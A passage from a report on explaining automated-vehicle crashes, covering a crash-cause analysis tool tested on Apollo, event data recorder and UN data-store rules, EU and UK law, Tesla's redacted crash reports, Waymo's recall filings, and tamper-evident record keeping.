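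1. Did Apollo wrongly decide that it could ignore the other road user?
2. Did it predict the wrong path?
3. Did it make a bad decision, such as overtaking?
4. Did it plan an unsafe speed?
5. Did the car fail to follow the plan, for example because it skidded?

In one recording, Apollo overtakes a vehicle at an intersection because it has failed to predict another vehicle's path. By the time it predicts that path correctly and decides to yield, it is travelling at 39 km/h and is less than 14 m away. The program cuts the recording from 17 seconds to 4 and reports the wrong prediction, the decision to overtake, the unsafe speed and the skidding.

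Sun and colleagues applied the program to 110 simulated crashes and found at least one of the five causes in 103. All the crashes happened in rain or snow, and the program reported loss of control in all 103, so the rate is less impressive than it seems. The loss-of-control label also doesn't help an engineer tell those 103 crashes apart.

A stricter test used 1,206 crashes from versions of Apollo with deliberately added faults. The program gave the correct result for 96% of the crashes with prediction faults and 86% of those with planning faults. Planning faults were harder because they often produced several related problems at once. If one problem lasted much longer than the others, the researchers counted it as the main cause. This rule could work for the Tempe crash, where the wrong path predictions lasted several seconds, but it suits the San Francisco crash poorly because the decisive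 error there was a single judgement at the moment of impact.

The program would probably report a wrong path prediction for Tempe, if it could link the changing objects to one woman. An engineer would still have to discover that the car's software had discarded her tracking history. For San Francisco, the program would leave out the most important part, because it discards everything after the first collision. Sun and colleagues considered any later movement irrelevant to the crash.

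The program also depends on what the driving software records. Sun and colleagues tried it on recordings from Autoware. The recordings lacked two of the fields it needed, so it could not detect when the software had wrongly ignored a road user or made a bad driving decision.

Unlike CEMA, ACAV does not rerun the planner under changed conditions, so the "causes" it reports are errors that preceded the crash but may not have made a difference. The newer method from Yaacov and colleagues (2026) tests whether obstacles made a difference by removing them and repeating the simulation. Engineers could use a program like ACAV to find the few seconds that matter, then change one thing at a time and rerun the planner. For Tempe, they could make Uber's original software keep the woman's tracking history and leave everything else unchanged, including the one-second suppression.

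## What vehicles must record and what companies disclose

Investigators reconstructed the Tempe and San Francisco crashes from detailed logs that Uber and Cruise had kept. Most laws require a vehicle to store much less, mainly events such as braking or an impact. Some newer rules also require a record of what the software perceived, such as the objects it detected, but hardly any require the reason for a manoeuvre. Other rules determine how much of this data a company must report and how much it may keep secret.

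### Event data recorders

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of data around a crash, including the car's speed, its braking and the state of its airbags. The EU requires one in new cars, and UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) contains the technical requirements. The United States doesn't require recorders but regulates those that manufacturers choose to install. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a December 2024 rule extended the required recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 readings per second to 10. Manufacturers objected that this was hard to engineer, so in May 2026 NHTSA delayed the change, which will now phase in over four years from September 2028.

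A 20-second recording would cover the whole Tempe timeline, but it still wouldn't show how the software had classified the woman.

A recorder also has to notice the crash. A common trigger is a change in speed of 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Suppose a 2,000 kg car travelling at 60 km/h hits a 70 kg pedestrian and carries her along:

new speed = 60 × 2,000 / 2,070 ≈ 58 km/h

The car loses only about 2 km/h, so the recorder may save nothing unless something else triggers it, such as a bonnet that pops up to protect pedestrians.

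### The UN's data store for automated driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without input from the driver. Cars with such a system must also have a data storage system for automated driving, known as a DSSAD. It stores a dated and timed entry when:

- the system switches on or off
- it issues a takeover request, or limits the effect of the driver's input
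- it starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre
- it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping because the driver hasn't responded
- the car detects a collision, or the event data recorder triggers
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

Some entries must include a reason, which for a takeover request could be a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver or a system failure. These codes explain why control changed hands, but not why the car braked. The entry for an emergency manoeuvre doesn't have to identify the object that triggered the manoeuvre.

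UN Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general, goes further. According to UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the data store must record timed events, such as leaving the conditions the system was designed for, as well as the vehicle's motion and sensor data around a trigger such as a collision. *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that the UN's working group on recorders approved definitions for "detected objects" in February 2026, which brings what the vehicle perceived into the record. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a draft correction that would make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it.

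In San Francisco, such a window around the first contact would have included the car's false detection of a side collision and most of the dragging, but not the last 1.8 seconds before the car stopped. California law requires automated vehicles to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. That minimum would have omitted the pull-over, which began after the impact.

The new UN rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. The responsible UN forum adopted them on 24 June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027.

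The United States takes part through a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation doesn't automatically change US law, and the law firm considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its own rules.

### A plastic sheet on the motorway

Suppose a car brakes hard on a motorway because perception has mistaken a plastic sheet for a solid obstacle, and a truck hits it from behind. The records would differ as follows:

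| Record | Likely contents | Could an engineer find the mistake from it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Falling speed, brakes on, impact | No |
| Regulation 157 data store | Emergency manoeuvre, collision, times | No |
| Regulation 185 data store | Events, motion, detected objects, camera images | Possibly, by comparing the detected object with the images |
| A planner's reason code, which none of these rules requires | "Obstacle in lane" | No, because the code repeats the false fact |

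Images and records of what the car perceived are therefore more useful than a reason code for finding a perception error. But if there was also a slow van ahead, an engineer would need the planner's reason, or a rerun of the planner, to find out whether the van or the perception error made the car brake.

### EU and UK law

The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to automated vehicles, though research papers often assume they do. These duties include automatic logging and clear information for the organisations that use a system. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older laws, including the EU's vehicle approval laws, from most of the Act's provisions. The Act instead requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. A logging duty would therefore apply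 to carmakers through vehicle approval law. The confusion may arise partly because the Act lists AI safety components in the management of road traffic as high-risk, which could cover a system that controls traffic lights.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles. Under the original scheme, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves. It adds requirements for parking, including speed limits, safety distances and test scenarios.

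Omeiza and colleagues cite the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the source of a right to an explanation. They argue that vehicles should not be exempt, because a vehicle's movements reveal where and when a passenger travels. The GDPR does protect that location data, but its rules on automated decisions concern decisions about a person based on personal data, such as refusing a loan. Braking for a cyclist doesn't fit that description well.

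In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require companies to collect and share safety information, but the details depend on later regulations. Omeiza and Kunze quote an earlier recommendation from the National Physical Laboratory, reported by the Law Commission, that automated decisions "must be explainable" and that vehicles should store key data from before, during and after an accident. They criticise the Commission's paper for not developing this in more detail. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a UK study, is more specific. The data store it describes would cover incidents with pedestrians and cyclists, which event recorders can miss, as well as the operator's inputs, the driving environment and system faults. This would give investigators a good deal of evidence, but it would not include the planner's reason for a manoeuvre.

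### Proposals to record reasons

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and autonomous systems, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant data on the system's internal state, so that investigators could find out what a robot did and why. "Ethical" refers to the duty to have such a record, not to moral reasoning in the machine.

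In a car, the internal state could include an explanation log that is linked to the event recorder and uses the same clock. When the recorder triggered, the car would save the planner's latest reasons, the facts behind them, and the software and map versions. Autoware's planning factors could supply some of these entries with little extra work. To cover failures like the one in Tempe, the log would also need the planner's reasons for not braking.

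Carmakers with learned planners might have nothing to put in such a log. A September 2026 proposal for heavy vehicles, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R169* (2026), would not require a recorder to store a data element if the vehicle has no system designed to supply it. This exemption is sensible for a missing sensor, but if regulators applied it to reasons, a company could avoid the requirement to record them by using a planner that doesn't produce any.

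According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan summarised views from governments and industry at the UN and found broad agreement that end-to-end systems should not be a special case and that finding the root cause of a failure is important. Japan proposes exploring explainability as the basis for root-cause analysis, which could lead to amendments to Regulation 185.

The standard IEEE 7001, from 2021, offers a way to specify how much explanation a system should provide. It has separate scales from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users and accident investigators. These are the levels for users:

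| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
| 1 | Written information, such as a manual with example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs |

IEEE 7001 doesn't set the level of transparency a car must reach, so a regulator or buyer has to choose one. Its scale also doesn't measure whether explanations are faithful to the planner's decisions. A language model with no access to the planner could appear to satisfy Level 3, or even Level 5, by describing the road plausibly. The standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of behaviour, which should exclude such a system, but an assessor would need a counterfactual test to detect it.

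### The stationary Teslas

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes in which driving automation was in use shortly before impact. NHTSA publishes much of the information, but companies can ask it to withhold some fields as confidential business information.

Two fatal crashes from October 2025 show how much redaction can remove. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's redacted reports. In Florida, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a freeway at about 9:25 pm, and one truck knocked it into another. In Arizona, a Model 3 stopped on a freeway just after 3 am, and a pickup hit it from behind. Both drivers died. According to the reports, each car was at 0 mph with a driver assistance system verified as engaged.

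Tesla redacted the crash narrative, the software version and the field for the system's operating area in both reports. The public could learn that the cars had stopped, but not what triggered the stops. There are several possibilities:

- Perception may have reported an obstacle that wasn't there.
- The driver may have stopped responding to warnings, so the system brought the car to a halt.
- The driver may have braked.
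- A fault may have stopped the car.

TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* says the reports suggest that a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. A system could meet that description even if it was no longer in control when the car stopped.

A data store like the one in Regulation 157 would help show whether the driver didn't respond, the driver braked or the system failed, because it has entries for each. But the regulation doesn't cover Level 2 systems. An event data recorder might not help either. A car slowing from 110 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about 10 seconds to stop, so a 5-second recording would miss the start of the braking even if the truck hit the car the moment it stopped. A 20-second recording would include it if the truck hit the car within about 10 seconds of its stopping.

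Tesla probably has much more detailed logs, and NHTSA can see what the company redacted, but other drivers of the same cars can't. In April 2026, the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under the UN rules for driver assistance, and Popa expected an EU-wide vote in October. Popa also reports that the regulator sealed its safety review of the system at Tesla's request, so people outside the approval process could not check whether the review had considered unexplained stops.

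### Waymo's recall filings

A US recall report must contain more information than a redacted crash report. The manufacturer must describe the defect and the repair, estimate how many vehicles have the defect, and give a chronology of the events that led to the recall. NHTSA then publishes the report. Waymo filed recalls in 2026 after its driverless cars entered freeway construction closures.

The public can learn from such filings which situation the software handled badly and that the company regards this as a safety defect. But a phrase like "entered a construction closure" describes what happened, not why. Perception may have missed the cones, or detected them without recognising that they closed the road. The map may have shown the lane as open, or the planner may have scored the closed route above a sudden stop in traffic. Each cause would require a different repair and pose a different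 risk elsewhere. For example, a car that missed the cones on a freeway might also miss them on a city street.

A recall filing can go into that much detail. In 2024, after one of its cars hit a utility pole in Phoenix, Waymo's filing listed conditions that had to hold together for such a collision. In simplified form:

pole_in_road ∧ no_hard_road_edge_on_map ∧ low_damage_score ∧ pole_in_planned_path → collision possible

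The damage score is the software's estimate of how much harm hitting an object would do. Waymo's filing comes close to publishing the triggering conditions. Readers learned that both perception and the map were involved, and engineers at other companies could check their own software for the same combination. But they couldn't verify Waymo's conclusion from the filing, because it didn't include the underlying data.

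### The case for confidentiality

Companies have reasonable grounds for withholding some of this information. A crash narrative may reveal how a planner works, and camera footage shows the faces of people who did not agree to be filmed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, told NHTSA that the UN proposal could put confidential business information and privacy at risk. It also opposed having to report the same crash through two systems, and warned that someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy could count as injured under the UN's definition. SAFE, a US energy security group, has questioned the UN proposal's requirements for standardised data access and reporting after deployment.

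A company that reports candidly may also look worse than a competitor that says little, and lawyers may use its explanation against it. One answer is to separate safety investigations from blame. The UK's 2024 Act does this by creating inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent future harm and have no role in assigning liability.

None of this justifies withholding everything. In its pole filing, Waymo disclosed the conditions that led to a crash without publishing any code. Tesla could have stated whether its cars stopped for a detected obstacle, an unresponsive driver or a fault. That would tell drivers whether to watch for sudden stops and would give competitors little. Tesla has even less reason to keep the software version secret, since owners can usually read it on the car's screen. Without it, the public can't tell whether Tesla has since replaced the software involved.

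### Storage and triggers

The suppliers' association CLEPA warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requirements to keep non-essential data would raise the cost of cloud storage. This is a serious concern for raw sensor data, and a good argument for selecting it carefully. At the 5 GB per second that Saxena and colleagues give for a test car, a 14-second window would take up 70 GB. But it is a poor argument against keeping reasons, which take up far less space. If a planner produced 1 kB of reasons ten times a second, the same window would need 140 kB, and an eight-hour day would need 288 MB.

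A working group of the Japanese Digital Agency's *Study of Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI Era* heard the concern that collecting data indiscriminately could produce a mass of unnecessary data and still miss something important.

Most recorders save data only when triggered, and a trigger can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough. In a 2026 paper on heavy vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers and suppliers argued that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storage that has to last several months. Routine hard braking could fill the memory and overwrite the crash data. A recorder triggered only by collisions, however, misses every near miss. The safety data protocol from the ITU (2022), the UN's telecommunications agency, is meant to detect and record near misses too. It focuses on the driving system's behaviour and its results, so it could identify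 a dangerous merge without recording why the planner chose it.

### Records written by an interested party

Regulation 157 requires the data store to resist manipulation, and Sidley reports a similar requirement in the new UN text. One common technique is to chain the records together. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Each new fingerprint also covers the previous one:

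hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

If someone alters a record, its fingerprint changes, and so do all the later ones. The person could hide the change by recalculating those fingerprints, so the car should regularly send its latest one to an outside body, such as a regulator. The body can later use it to check whether anyone has changed the records. It doesn't receive the records when the car sends the fingerprint, which protects trade secrets and privacy.

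Protection against tampering covers a record only after the car has written it, so a false entry, such as the side collision in Cruise's data, can pass every such check. The manufacturer writes the software that creates the record and decides what counts as a "crosswalk" stop or a side collision. Under the UN text, it also supplies the information investigators need to interpret the data.

Companies can also leave things out when they turn a record into a report. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the San Francisco crash, which omitted that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The car had recorded the dragging, so a more detailed recorder would not have prevented the omission, but giving investigators direct access to the data might have.

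Under guidance that SAE International proposed for the new UN rules, a manufacturer would have to analyse and explain the root cause of any collision during its approval tests. If its system had helped cause the crash, it would have to show before approval how it had dealt with the causes. Of these measures, this one comes closest to requiring reasons, but the manufacturer would still be explaining its own failure. An approval authority could check the explanation by asking for the stored inputs and the exact software version, then having an independent laboratory run a counterfactual test.
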